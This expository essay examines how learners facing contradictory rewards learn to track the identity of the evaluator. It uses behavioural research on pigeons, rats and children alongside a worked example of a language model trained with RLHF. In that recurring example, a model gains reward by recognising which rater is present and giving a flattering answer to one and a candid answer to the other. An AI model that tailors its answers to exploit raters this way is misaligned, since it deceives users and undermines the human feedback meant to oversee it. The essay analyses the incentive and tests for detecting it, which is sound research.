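# How learners under contradictory reinforcement come to track the identity of the reinforcer

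## Contradictory reinforcement, explained with two raters who disagree

Contradictory reinforcement occurs when different evaluators reward incompatible responses to the same task. A child may tell a joke that gets a laugh from one grandparent and a cold stare from the other. A language model may receive scores from several people who want different things from the same answer. In both cases, the learner can get more reward by working out who is judging than by studying the task alone. Whether learners actually do this is an empirical question.

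Most of the vocabulary comes from laboratory work on pigeons and rats, above all from Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the response it follows more frequent, such as grain for a pecking pigeon or praise for a child. In machine learning, a number called the reward serves the same purpose. A contingency is the rule that determines which responses are reinforced and when. The evaluator is the person or system that delivers the reinforcement, such as an adult, a paid rater, a user or an automated judge.

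### One essay, two raters

Suppose a writer asks a language model whether an essay is good, and the essay's argument has a flaw. The model can give a candid answer, which points out the flaw, or an agreeable one, which praises the essay. Rater A gives 1 to the candid answer and 0 to the agreeable one. Rater B does the reverse. Each episode consists of one essay, one answer and one score, and B is the rater in a fraction q of the episodes.

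The essay is the task content, meaning the features of the task that would matter whoever was evaluating. An evaluator cue is anything the learner can perceive that indicates which evaluator is present or what that evaluator rewards, such as a name at the top of the prompt or a phrase that B tends to use. The agreeable answer here is a case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or good advice calls for something else. The arithmetic below would be the same if B were the rater with the better judgement.

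### Hidden raters, named raters and a choice of raters

Psychologists classify such arrangements by what the learner can perceive and choose. In a mixed schedule, two or more contingencies alternate without a signal. For example, raters A and B take turns, but the model's input contains only the essays and doesn't show which rater is scoring.

Rewards can reveal who is giving them, even when the rater is hidden. *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring*, a study of children with autism, ran a mixed schedule over ten 30-second intervals. Half of the intervals rewarded accurate self-recording, and the other half rewarded the absence of a repetitive behaviour. The experimenters held back all praise and food until the end of the session, since a reward after each interval could have revealed which rule was in force. The two-rater example would have the same problem if each rater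 stayed for many episodes in a row. If A and B alternated in runs of ten episodes, a model that switched its answer after every zero would lose the first episode of each run and win the other nine, for an average of 0.9. A model that stuck to one answer would average 0.5. The switching model would do better because it used the reward as an evaluator cue. The example therefore assumes that the rater is chosen at random for each episode.

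A multiple schedule alternates contingencies as a mixed schedule does, but gives each its own signal, which is the only difference between the two in Ferster and Skinner's glossary. Adding the rater's name to the top of each prompt therefore turns the mixed schedule into a multiple one. If the model then learns to answer differently depending on the name, the name has become a discriminative stimulus, which is a stimulus that evokes a response because the response was reinforced in its presence. *Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) gives the example of a rat that gets water for turning around while techno plays and for pressing a lever while classical music plays. Stimulus control is the degree to which behaviour changes when a given stimulus changes. The signal can also be a person, as in experiments with children who came to respond to one adult and not to another.

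In a concurrent schedule, the contingencies are available at the same time and the learner chooses between them. Here A and B sit at neighbouring desks, and the model chooses which desk to bring its answer to. Its choices now determine the share q. A model that takes candid answers to A every time earns 1 without ever learning what B likes, though it still has to tell the desks apart. If the model instead gave one answer to both raters and received the sum of their scores, it would get 1 for either answer, and knowing the raters would not raise its score.

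Experimenters combine these forms. In *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, people could respond on the left or right of a screen while a flashing red or blue circle indicated which of two concurrent schedules was in force. Each colour lasted a minute. Within each schedule, responses on one side occasionally produced reinforcers and responses on the other never did. This resembles the named-rater version of the example, with a coloured circle in place of the name.

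### From raters' judgements to a trained model

A language model in training is a policy, a rule that turns inputs into responses. Human judgements are expensive, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until the gap between them, d, fits the raters' choices. The predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^−d). The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy.

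When A's and B's choices go into this procedure without their names, the candid answer wins 70% of the comparisons at q = 0.3, and the gap that fits is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At q = 0.02 the gap is ln 49, or about 3.9. A single rater who always preferred candour but clicked the wrong button 30% of the time would also produce a gap of 0.85, so the fit represents two people's firm and opposite views as one lukewarm preference. The rater's identity is hidden context here, meaning information that affected the judgement but that the reward model never receives.

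The penalty determines how strongly a gap of 0.85 affects the policy. With a weak penalty, the policy nearly always gives the candid answer and earns an average reward close to 0.7 from the two raters. With a penalty weight of 1 and a starting point that favours neither answer, the formula in Liu and colleagues gives a 30% rate of agreeable answers. The policy answers agreeably equally often with both raters, so its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and no choice of penalty can raise it above 0.7.

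Under the standard model, all raters share one preference mechanism, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters can bias the scores. A common fix is to multiply the gap by a reliability number for each rater. This works well enough for careless raters but badly for B, because any positive number makes B a noisy copy of A.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that disagreement between real raters, like that between A and B, is not simple noise. It sorts the sources of disagreement in human preference data into ten categories and traces most disagreements to underspecified tasks or response style. It also shows that standard reward models fail to account for the divergence. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data (2026)* raises the further possibility that annotation conditions shift a rater's judgements, in which case one person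 might amount to two evaluators, one when rested and another when tired.

Neither finding shows how much a learner gains by tracking who the rater is. Two people may read a vague prompt differently today and swap readings tomorrow, in which case knowing who is rating doesn't help predict the rating. Identity is useful to a learner only when the raters differ consistently from one episode to the next, as A and B do.

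### What it is worth to know the rater

A model that cannot tell the raters apart earns 1 − q on average by always answering candidly and q by always answering agreeably. Mixing the two at random earns something in between, so the best it can do is max(q, 1 − q). A model that always identifies the rater correctly can earn 1, so perfect tracking raises the best average reward by the smaller of q and 1 − q.

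| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Best average reward without knowing the rater | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Average reward with perfect tracking | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Value of perfect tracking | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Ratio of hits to false alarms above which a cue pays | 2.33 | 49 |
| Accuracy above which a cue pays, if it is equally accurate for both raters | 70% | 98% |

Over a thousand episodes, perfect tracking earns 300 extra rewards in one case and 20 in the other. The small-q case has come up in research on chatbots trained with feedback from simulated users, only a few of whom were open to manipulation.

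Real cues mislead, which is where the lower rows of the table come from. Let the cue point to B on a share h of B's episodes (the hit rate) and, wrongly, on a share f of A's episodes (the false-alarm rate). Take q below one half, so that candour is the sensible default, and compare a model that is always candid with one that answers agreeably only when the cue points to B. On B's episodes the second model gains a reward whenever the cue is right, which adds qh. On A's episodes it throws a reward away whenever the cue is wrong, which costs (1 − q)f. The change in average reward is

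qh − (1 − q)f,

and this is positive only when h/f exceeds (1 − q)/q.

A cue has to be very accurate to reach the figure of 49. Suppose a cue correctly indicates B in 90% of B's episodes and wrongly indicates B in 5% of A's. At q = 0.3, following it raises the average reward by 0.235. At q = 0.02, following it lowers the average reward by 0.031, because A is so common that when the cue indicates B, the rater is still A about 73% of the time. Even a cue that never missed B would raise the average reward at this q only if it wrongly indicated B in fewer than about 2% of A's episodes.

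The same sum appears in signal detection theory, the mathematics of classifying uncertain signals. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) presents an equation that weights each of four outcomes (correct detection, miss, false alarm, correct rejection) by its probability and its payoff. With payoffs of 1 for a rewarded answer and 0 for an unrewarded one, it gives the result above. It also shows that a rare evaluator can matter a good deal if its payoffs are large enough. If B handed out 10 where A hands out 1, the threshold at q = 0.02 would drop from 49 to 4.9, and the cue that lowered the expected payoff by 0.031 would instead raise it by 0.131.

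When a cue is equally accurate whichever rater is present, the condition simplifies, and the learner should follow the cue if its accuracy exceeds 1 − q, the share of the more common rater. McLinn and Stephens (2006) arrived at this rule for animals in *What makes information valuable*. Their model predicts that an animal should follow a signal when its reliability exceeds the certainty of the environment, and should otherwise pick the option that is usually right.

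Many cues vary in strength. The user's tone may be slightly or strongly typical of B, so the learner has to set a criterion, the point on the scale beyond which it switches to the agreeable answer. A stricter criterion gives fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this trade-off with two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. With that separation and q = 0.3, a learner using the best criterion switches in 72% of B's episodes and 8% of A's. This adds about 0.16, a little over half of what perfect tracking would add. At q = 0.02, the best criterion is so strict that the learner switches in only 17% of B's episodes, and the gain is about 0.002, less than a tenth of the 0.02 that perfect tracking would add.

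### The general form, and when it falls to zero

None of this needs essays, or exactly two raters. Write x for the task content, e for the evaluator, a for the response and R(x, e, a) for the reward to expect. The value of tracking the evaluator is

V = E[ max over a of R(x, e, a) ] − E[ max over a of E( R(x, e, a) | x ) ].

The formula takes the expected best reward for a learner that knows both the content and the evaluator when it chooses, and subtracts the expected best reward for a learner that knows only the content. The difference is never negative, because the informed learner can ignore the evaluator's identity. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes the same comparison for any decision problem, and calls an observation "material" if removing it lowers the best attainable utility. Replacing e with the cue gives the value of an imperfect cue. In the two-rater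 example with q below one half, that value is the larger of qh − (1 − q)f and zero.

V is zero if the evaluators favour the same response, even if their scores differ. Suppose B also preferred candour but gave lower scores than A, with 0.6 for the candid answer and 0.1 for the agreeable one. The model's reward would depend heavily on who was rating, but identifying the rater would not increase it, because the candid answer would be the best choice either way.

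V is also zero if the content already reveals who is evaluating. If A rates only essays and B only poems, a model that is candid about essays and agreeable about poems earns 1 without tracking the rater, so adding the names to the prompt doesn't help. The content may also reveal the rater only partly. Suppose q is still 0.3 overall, but B rates 90% of the poems and 10% of the essays (which makes a quarter of the tasks poems). A model that uses only the content now earns 0.9, so the names are worth 0.1, down from 0.3.

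This case makes it hard to work out what a model has learned, because its answers can change with the rater even if it doesn't track raters. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy "responds to" a variable if intervening on that variable can change the decision, even if the effect passes through other variables. Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from the high school they attended. If race influences which school an applicant attends, the prediction responds to race even though race is not one of its inputs. The essays and poems work the same way. If A replaces B, the poems stop coming and the model's answers turn candid.

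### Why a learner may miss a cue that pays

V measures an incentive by comparing the best possible policy with the cue to the best possible policy without it. The theorems in Everitt and colleagues also concern optimal policies. A learner that starts from nothing and improves by trial and error may never reach an optimal policy.

In McLinn and Stephens's experiment, blue jays chose on each trial between two stimuli, one of which led to food, while a third stimulus gave a more or less reliable hint. The birds followed the hint when it was reliable and the environment uncertain, and ignored it when it was unreliable and the environment predictable, roughly as the model predicts. But they favoured the option that was usually correct. They sometimes ignored the hint when it would have helped, and they ignored it when both strategies were equally rewarded. Results from experiments on where learners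 place a criterion are also mixed. According to Koß and colleagues, people shift their criterion too little when one response is rewarded more often than the other, while animals sometimes shift theirs too far.

The physical form of the cue also matters, even when it carries the same information. Ferster and Skinner usually put their coloured lights behind the key that the pigeon pecked. They report weaker control when they changed the colour of the box's general lighting instead.

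A rare evaluator also creates a sampling problem. Suppose a model at q = 0.02 has settled on candid answers but gives an agreeable one in 5% of episodes, chosen at random. In a thousand episodes, it will give about one agreeable answer to B and about 49 to A, who won't reward them. Unless the model already distinguishes B's episodes from A's, it will learn that agreeable answers are rarely rewarded.

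Johansson's experiments show step by step how a learner can act on a simple rule before the full one. The learner was a reasoning program that forms explicit rules from feedback, each with a confidence value. Its task was to go left or right depending on a sample symbol and the position of another symbol. The sample is a conditional discriminative stimulus, one that alters what another stimulus signals. A rater's name is also one when it changes which response a flawed essay calls for. After a single success, the program held the full rule with a confidence of 0.15 and a cruder one, which ignored the sample, with 0.21. It acted on the cruder rule until failures counted against it. It eventually got 100% right, without feedback, over three blocks of twelve trials. The crude rule failed often in that task, whereas "Always be candid" fails once in fifty episodes at q = 0.02, so the pressure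 to replace it is much weaker.

### Telling control by the evaluator from control by the content

Suppose that after training, the model is mostly candid when A rates and mostly agreeable when B does. If A happened to see more essays and B more poems, the model could have learned to respond either to the rater or to the type of text. Four tests distinguish between these possibilities.

| Test | If the evaluator cue controls the answer | If the content controls the answer |
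|---|---|---|
| Same essay, with A's name and then with B's | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Same name, with an essay and then with a poem | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
| A and B exchange what they reward, and training continues on tasks that both of them rate | The answers under the two names trade places | The answers under both names shift together or not at all |
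| The names are random or missing | The answers follow the random names, or fall back on a default | Nothing changes |

The basic test is to change the name on an essay and leave the text the same. Ferster and Skinner show an animal's sensitivity to colour in the same way, by showing that it reacts differently to different colours. How much more often the model answers agreeably under B's name measures how strongly the name controls its answers. Because the essay stays the same, the difference can't come from the content, as it could if A simply replaced B. A test that varies the content under a fixed name is still necessary, because the model may use both, with B's name changing its answers to poems but not to essays. The tester should also withhold reward during the trials, as Johansson did in his test phases, or the learner may learn the answer from the test itself.

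Swapping the contingencies separately tests whether the names matter because of what each rater rewards. A language model might flatter B for another reason, such as B's name resembling that of a notoriously vain person in its pretraining text. If the model begins flattering A and answering B candidly once A rewards agreeable answers and B candid ones, the contingencies explain the difference. Johansson's program went through such a reversal on a simpler task. It had reached 100% on the original rule, climbed back to 75% in the last of four blocks of training on the reversed rule, and then scored 91.7% in a test without feedback.

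Not every learner adjusts that fast. In one of Ferster and Skinner's experiments, two rats worked for food throughout, and while a buzzer sounded they also had to keep responding to put off electric shocks. One rat received only 2 shocks in a whole session. The experimenters then disconnected the shocks but kept the buzzer. The rats kept responding as before, and the pauses that would once have brought shocks became clearly more common only after four sessions. By the fifteenth session, the old rule would have delivered about 194 shocks. When the experimenters restored the shocks, the old behaviour returned very quickly. A tester who had stopped after the second session would have wrongly concluded that the shocks had no effect on how the rats responded.

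Shuffling the names keeps every cue familiar and breaks only its link to the rater. At q = 0.3, a perfect tracker that still relies on the shuffled names drops from 1 to 0.58, below the 0.7 it would get by ignoring them. A model that uses only content loses nothing. Ferster and Skinner went further and reversed a cue, a visual "clock" that changed with the time since the last food. Their birds normally responded faster as the next feeding approached. When the experimenters ran the clock backwards, the pattern of responding reversed too.

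Removing the names altogether turns the multiple schedule back into a mixed one. This is the easiest of the tests to run but also the easiest to misread, because a prompt without a name may not have appeared in training, and the model's answers could change for that reason alone. Ferster and Skinner make the same point about novel stimuli in general. This risk is a good reason to shuffle the names before removing them.

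## Children who responded to one adult and not another

An adult can become a discriminative stimulus for a child, much as a coloured light does for a pigeon. Redd and Birnbrauer (1969), in *Adults as discriminative stimuli for different reinforcement contingencies with retarded children*, tested this with two adults and a group of children with intellectual disabilities. One adult, usually called the contingent adult, gave food and praise for play. The other, the noncontingent adult, gave reinforcement at fixed intervals, whatever the children were doing.

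The experimenters analysed two of the children individually. These children played when the contingent adult came into the room, but the noncontingent adult had no influence on what they did. The adult had given nothing at the moment of entry, so the children can't have been reacting to food or praise. Both adults brought treats, so the result also counts against the idea that children liven up for anyone who brings them.

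Two adults differ in many ways besides what they reward. Redd and Birnbrauer mention sex, familiarity and status, and a child might play for one adult because of any of these. To check, they put play on extinction, withholding the reinforcement it used to produce. Then the adults exchanged roles, so the one who had rewarded play now gave reinforcement on a timetable and the other rewarded play.

Exchanging the adults' roles did not change their sex or status. If the children had been playing for the first contingent adult because of who that person was, they should have kept doing so after the exchange. Instead, the conditioning worked again with the roles reversed. Having raters A and B exchange what they reward follows the same logic. Redd and Birnbrauer concluded that contingent reinforcement outweighed the other differences between the adults, which is a weaker claim than saying those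 differences had no effect. A familiar adult might still have gained control faster than a stranger, but two children are too few to tell.

The experimenters then ran four more tests with one of the children to see how general and strong the adults' control was. Tests on a single child can show that such control is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would develop in other children.

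### How much the children stood to gain

The two adults differed, but they didn't contradict each other. A child who played all the time would have received all the reinforcement either adult offered. If playing had no downside for the child, there was therefore no benefit in tracking which adult was present.

Play does take effort, though, which gives the child a reason to tell the adults apart. Suppose that each adult is present half the time, that the contingent adult's reward for play is worth 1, and that the effort of playing subtracts 0.1. A child who plays only for the contingent adult saves 0.1 whenever the other adult is present, and so gains an average of 0.05 over a child who always plays. With two raters who want opposite answers and rate equally often, perfect tracking gains 0.5, ten times as much.

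It is a little surprising, then, that the adults gained control at all. They probably did because the children didn't need to compare whole strategies. A child who starts out inactive and happens to play in front of the contingent adult gets food for it, while playing in front of the noncontingent adult doesn't change when the food comes. Play therefore grows stronger with the contingent adult, and there is no particular reason for it to grow stronger with the other, even if the child would lose very little by playing for both.

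### An adult who used both rules

In a related experiment, *Effects of Mixed Reinforcement Contingencies on Adults' Control of Children's Behavior*, Redd (1969) added a third kind of adult. The participants were two boys with severe intellectual disabilities, each in a different play group. A contingent adult reinforced cooperative play, a noncontingent adult gave reinforcement whether or not the boy played cooperatively, and a mixed adult sometimes did one and sometimes the other.

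The contingent adult gained control of the boys' behaviour and the noncontingent adult didn't, as in the experiment with Birnbrauer. The mixed adult's presence didn't gain control either, but the boys came to respond to what he was doing. When he withheld reinforcement while they weren't playing, they began to play cooperatively. When he gave it to them for nothing, they stayed in the inactive positions they had started from.

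To see why his behaviour was informative, consider what he would do under each rule.

| | Rule in force: reward play only | Rule in force: reward regardless |
|---|---|---|
| The boy sits still | The adult withholds | The adult gives |
| The boy plays | The adult gives | The adult gives |

Only the top row differs. A boy who is already playing gets rewarded under both rules, so he can't tell which one applies. A boy who sits still can find out by waiting to see whether a treat arrives. If it does, he can keep sitting, and if it doesn't, he should start playing. He loses only a little time whenever the rule changes.

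The mixed adult's identity was a poor cue to which rule applied because it was the same under both. Whether he gave or withheld reinforcement was a better cue. A learner that doesn't respond to an evaluator's identity may therefore still be sensitive to evaluators, through a finer cue that predicts the contingency better than identity does. The switching model in the two-rater example used its scores similarly.

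Half of Redd's result could have a simpler explanation. A treat that arrives while a boy is sitting still may just reinforce sitting still, without him learning anything about the rule. That would account for the inactivity after free reinforcement. It less easily explains why withholding reinforcement led to cooperative play in particular. For that, the boys presumably needed some experience of times when only play was reinforced, which both the contingent adult and the mixed adult had given them. Because the study had only two boys, it is a good demonstration that the effect is possible but provides little evidence beyond that.

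### Signals for a teacher's attention

Teachers act as mixed adults every day. The same teacher welcomes a child's question at one moment and can't answer it at the next, so the child can't tell from the teacher's presence whether asking will work. Tiger and Hanley (2004) developed a way of teaching preschool children to ask for attention at suitable times. An experimenter used one signal when attention was available and another when it wasn't, so a single person provided a multiple schedule in which reinforcement alternated with extinction.

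In a follow-up, the experimenters removed the signals after the children had learned to ask at the right times, creating a mixed schedule. The children kept asking at the right times, though they should have started asking at the wrong times too if the signals still controlled their behavior. Further tests suggested that something other than the signals now controlled when they asked.

The new cue was plausibly the adult's reaction to a request, since a child who asks once and gets no answer can tell which period it is. Whatever the cue was, the result affects how to interpret a test that removes the raters' names. The names may have mattered even if a model's answers still differ between A's and B's episodes without them. As the children's behaviour shows, a learner could first learn the difference from one signal and then come to rely on another.

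A later comparison found that, for seven children, a signal for the available periods alone worked about as well as separate signals for available and unavailable periods. The absence of a signal can evidently serve as a second signal. By the same reasoning, a learner could come to tell two evaluators apart when only one of them leaves a recognisable mark.

### When someone else takes over a child's treatment

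Most of the recent evidence on adults as cues comes from clinics that treat problem behaviour such as aggression or food refusal. A therapist usually starts the treatment, and a parent or teacher takes over later. Sometimes a behaviour that treatment had reduced returns after the handover. Researchers call this renewal, and it can also follow other changes in context, such as a new room or task.

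*An Evaluation of a Renewal-Mitigation Procedure for Inappropriate Mealtime Behavior* (Haney, 2020) describes how this happens with children who refuse food. A caregiver offers a spoonful, the child bats it away, and the caregiver gives up. Escaping the food reinforces the batting. Haney cites a review of 38 assessments in which escape was a reinforcer for 85% of the children. In treatment, a therapist keeps the spoon in place, so batting no longer brings escape. For a while, then, the child deals with two adults who respond differently to the same behaviour.

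The caregiver then learns the therapist's method and starts to use it. Both adults now follow the same rule, but the child has a history of successful refusal only with the caregiver. According to the theory Haney sets out, the context in which extinction took place has become a discriminative stimulus for extinction, and removing that context removes its effect on the behaviour.

Haney summarises an experiment by Ibañez and colleagues (2019) that followed this sequence deliberately. Caregivers first fed the children in a room arranged like a home and let refusal work. Therapists then fed them in an ordinary clinic room and did not let refusal work. The caregivers then returned to the home-like room and used the therapists' method. Refusal increased again in all three children tested for this, even though the caregivers used the method accurately. The person and the room changed together,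 so the experiment can't separate their effects. Haney also describes an earlier experiment by Kelley and colleagues (2018), in which renewal followed a change of feeder alone. Haney's own study of seven children found renewal after changes of person, changes of setting and changes of both.

Haney also reviewed the records of 24 children at a feeding clinic. Refusal returned in 44% of cases where a caregiver replaced a therapist and in 53% of cases where treatment moved from the clinic to the home.

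Other clinics have counted renewal in a wider range of problem behaviour. *Prevalence of renewal of problem behavior during context changes* (Muething, Call and colleagues, 2020) found it after 77 of 182 changes. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* (Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) covers the most changes. It studied 98 patients aged 2 to 27 and compared their results with those of earlier studies, including two by Falligant and colleagues.

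| Study | Patients | Renewal after a change of person | Renewal after a change of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muething and colleagues, day clinic | 67 | 42% of 64 | 42% of 118 |
| Falligant and colleagues, inpatients | 34 | 25% of 170 | 17% of 30 |
| Falligant and colleagues, outpatients | 47 | 39% of 31 | 29% of 136 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, outpatients | 98 | 25% of 405 | 23% of 96 |

### What the clinic figures can establish

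These percentages are a doubtful measure of how often the new person brought the problem back at a handover, because the counting method can record renewal by chance. Aggarwal and colleagues recorded renewal when the rate of problem behaviour in any of the three sessions after a change was higher than in all five sessions before it. If a child's rate merely fluctuated, with no trend and no ties, the highest of the eight sessions would fall among the last three in 3/8 of cases, or 37.5%, even if the new person had no effect.

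The true chance figure is probably lower than that, because treatment tends to push rates down over time and sessions with no problem behaviour produce ties. It is hard to say how much lower, because Aggarwal and colleagues didn't apply the same rule at points where nothing had changed. When they tried a looser rule that looks back only two sessions, the figure for changes of person rose from 25% to 40%, but the corresponding chance figure also rises, to 60%.

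The fourth and fifth sessions after a change are a bit more informative, because they weren't used to decide which cases counted as renewal. In the cases that did count, the behaviour had declined by then but was still above its earlier average. Some of that difference could again come from the selection, because picking cases in which five earlier sessions were all relatively low makes later sessions look high. Muething and colleagues report a threefold increase in the first session, followed by a decline to the earlier rate. Both studies therefore show the increase shrinking, but only theirs shows it disappearing within the period examined. The feeding experiments are better evidence that renewal is real, because the experimenters controlled what each adult did and when the adults changed.

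Even if all the counted cases are real, renewal was about as common after a change of person as after other changes of context. Across the four rows of the table, renewal followed 181 of 670 changes of person (27%) and 116 of 380 changes of setting (31%). Aggarwal and colleagues also counted changes of task, such as a move from reading to mathematics, and found renewal after 27% of 248. The differences between person, setting and task in their study were not statistically significant.

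Aggarwal and colleagues kept the reinforcement schedules constant across each change and excluded 33 cases in which two parts of the context changed at once, but they didn't measure how faithfully each new person carried out the treatment. Therapists coached the newcomers through an earpiece, but if a parent gave in even once or twice, the contingencies would really have differed, and the child would have been right to respond to that difference.

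The counts also don't distinguish a return to a familiar adult from the arrival of a new one, which matters for whether children track identity. A child who resumes refusing food with a parent may be responding to that parent, who used to give in. A child who resumes with a stranger has no such history with that adult, and may only be reacting to the absence of the therapist, whose presence signalled that refusal wouldn't work. Laboratory research suggests that renewal is stronger when the learner returns to the original context than when the context is new, so identity probably contributes something beyond novelty.

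Relapse also occurs in behaviour that no other person reinforces. Some children rock or hit themselves because of the sensation it produces, which psychologists call automatic reinforcement. *Prevalence of relapse of automatically maintained behavior resulting from context changes* reports that such behaviour returned after 36% of changes in the person giving treatment and 26% of changes in setting. Relapse followed a change of adult about as often as in the other clinics, even though the adult was not the source of the reinforcement. Adults may still have affected the behaviour through the treatment itself, for example by interrupting it, but these results make it hard to treat renewal as a direct measure of how well children track who rewards what.

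The effects of treatment can also carry over well from one person to another. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a study by Wacker and colleagues in which 25 young children learned to ask for what they wanted instead of misbehaving. The improvement extended reliably to other people and settings, but less reliably to new tasks.

Clinicians who want this result can encourage it in a few ways. According to Haney, researchers have tried starting treatment in several contexts, making the contexts more alike, and introducing a distinctive signal during extinction and carrying it into the new context. Like Tiger and Hanley's signal, this gives the child a better predictor of the rule than the adult's identity. Haney's own preventive procedure worked for all four children she tested it with after seeing renewal.

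### Familiar adults and strangers who follow the same rule

Redd and Birnbrauer's exchange of roles showed that familiarity wasn't the main reason for the children's play. Familiarity can still have an effect, as clinicians sometimes find during a functional analysis. In this assessment, an adult tests which contingencies affect a problem behaviour, for example by giving attention for it in one condition and a break from work in another.

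*Functional analysis results across a known and unknown assessor* compared two participants' behaviour with an assessor they knew and one they didn't. Familiarity affected both participants' behaviour at first, but with longer exposure they came to behave similarly with both assessors. We would expect this if people begin with habits or expectations about particular adults and give them up when the adults turn out to behave alike.

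A child has a much longer history with a parent than with an assessor. *Efficient Identification of Function* (Nicklow, 2019) compared assessments by caregivers and by clinical staff and concluded that the results may depend on the child's history with those caregivers. During a short assessment, a child could therefore still be responding to what a parent did last month.

### Closer to a real contradiction

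None of these experiments had two adults reward incompatible responses to the same task. In the feeding clinics, one adult had rewarded refusal and another had stopped rewarding it, but the two did not reward opposite behaviour at the same time. The nearest example of directly opposed reactions involves a single adult. Acker and O'Leary (1996), in *Inconsistency of mothers' feedback and toddlers' misbehavior and negative affect*, had mothers talk on the telephone while their toddlers needed attention. Some mothers reprimanded inappropriate demands consistently, and others followed one of several inconsistent strategies. When mothers reprimanded half the demands and responded warmly to the rest, the toddlers made demands at a high rate.

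If nothing indicates which demands will be reprimanded, the toddler has nothing to track. Demanding attention works half the time, and waiting quietly probably doesn't work at all during the call, so it makes sense to persist if a reprimand isn't too unpleasant. Suppose instead that one parent always reprimanded and the other always gave in. The overall proportion of reprimands could be the same, but the child could avoid nearly all of them by noticing which parent was on the telephone.

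An experiment with one autistic boy was closer in structure to the two-rater example, but it used signals instead of people. In *An Evaluation of Conditional Manding Using a Four-Component Multiple Schedule*, the experimenters taught the boy two requests. They then arranged four periods, with signals marking which requests would succeed, and taught him to make his requests according to the signals. Their reason was practical, since a child who asks at bedtime may well get a cuddle but won't get to play outside. Replacing the signals with two adults, each granting a different request and ignoring the other, would directly test whether a child can learn opposite rules from two people.

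## Which part of a compound cue takes control

An evaluator and a task always reach the learner together. The child tells a joke to a particular grandparent, and the language model gets an essay with a rater's name above it. Psychologists call such a combination a compound stimulus and its parts elements. Reward follows the whole compound, so a learner can't tell from a single reward whether the name or the essay mattered. A name can be worth tracking and still gain no control over behaviour if another element gained control first.

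Most of the evidence on which part of a compound cue takes control comes from pigeons and rats that responded to colours, shapes and sounds. None of these animals faced two evaluators, so applying the results to raters and their names is an inference.

### Two pigeons that learned different things

George Reynolds ran the classic experiment in 1961, which Vila and Monroy (2015) describe in *La atención en el pichón después de 50años*. Two pigeons worked on a multiple schedule whose signals alternated every three minutes. When the key showed a white triangle on a red background, pecking produced food at unpredictable times, about once every three minutes. When it showed a white circle on green, pecking never produced food. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the food and showed the four elements separately, with the shapes on black and the colours without shapes.

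One bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at red. Both had low rates for the circle and for green. The bird that pecked at red had a rate of zero for both the triangle and the circle, so its pecking gave no evidence that it had noticed shape. Either element alone signaled when food was available, and each bird seems to have relied on one. Reynolds concluded that an animal attends to a stimulus when that stimulus controls its responding, and much of the later literature uses "attention" in this sense. He did not explain why the two birds differed.

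Later experiments contradicted parts of this. Farthing and Hearst (1970) found pigeons more sensitive to colour than to shape. Wilkie and Masson (1976) measured how quickly birds learned about each element when it was later trained alone, and found that both had gained some control. Behaviorist Book Club's web page *Attention in the pigeon*, which summarises a 1979 experiment for practitioners, reports that the weaker element of a rewarded compound can also control behaviour.

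If hidden control of this kind occurs in language models, a model could have learned something about raters' names even if changing the name doesn't change its answers. A more sensitive test would check whether it learns a new rule based on those names faster than a model that has never seen them.

### Salience and earlier training

Some elements are more conspicuous, or salient, than others. Vila and Monroy repeated Reynolds's experiment with four students, who had 30 seconds to escape from a collapsing Maya temple on a computer screen by clicking on a hidden spot. A purple glyph and the right angle of a triangle both marked the spot. When the experimenters tested the two separately, the glyph controlled all four students' searching more strongly than the angle did. In a second experiment they varied the colour of the glyphs, and the geometry controlled searching more strongly.

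The best-known account of how elements compete is the Rescorla–Wagner equation of 1972. It comes from Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal precedes an outcome whatever the animal does. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give it as

ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_T).

Here V_A is the associative strength of element A, meaning how strongly A leads the animal to expect the outcome, and ΔV_A is the change in that strength on one trial. The salience of A is α, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The outcome's size sets λ, the most strength that the outcome can support. V_T is the total strength of all the elements present. The change in each element's strength depends on the same gap, λ − V_T, so a gain for one leaves less for the others. If a name and an essay start from zero and the essay is three times as salient, the essay ends up with three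 quarters of the strength and the name with one quarter.

Salience has no obvious meaning for a language model, which receives both a name and an essay as text. One guess is that a name on one line of a long prompt might be easier to miss early in training than a tone that runs through the whole message.

Which element takes control can depend more on the learner's history than on how the elements look. Johnson, Kinder and Scarboro (1969), in *Determination of selective stimulus control by part of a compound SΔ*, first taught eight pigeons to peck at a vertical line, a horizontal line, a red key and a green key, each shown alone, until each element drew about a quarter of the pecks. The birds then had two kinds of discrimination training. In compound training, pecking a vertical line on green produced food and pecking a horizontal line on red did not. In single training, only one element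 from each compound appeared. For example, a bird might get food for pecking the vertical line but not the horizontal line. Four birds began with single training and four with compound training. The experimenters then withheld food and tested all four elements alone.

| Element in the first test session | Share of pecks, single training first | Share of pecks, compound training first |
|---|---|---|
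| Paid in single training | 45–48% | 47–72% |
| Didn't pay in single training | almost none | 1.8% or less |
| Belonged only to the compound that paid | 21–28% | 8–39% |
| Belonged only to the compound that didn't pay | 21–33% | 7–14% |

In the birds that began with single training, the elements added later stayed near their starting level of one quarter, so five hours of compound training had taught the birds almost nothing about them. More surprisingly, the elements from single training also dominated when that training came second, although the elements that had appeared only in the compound kept some control.

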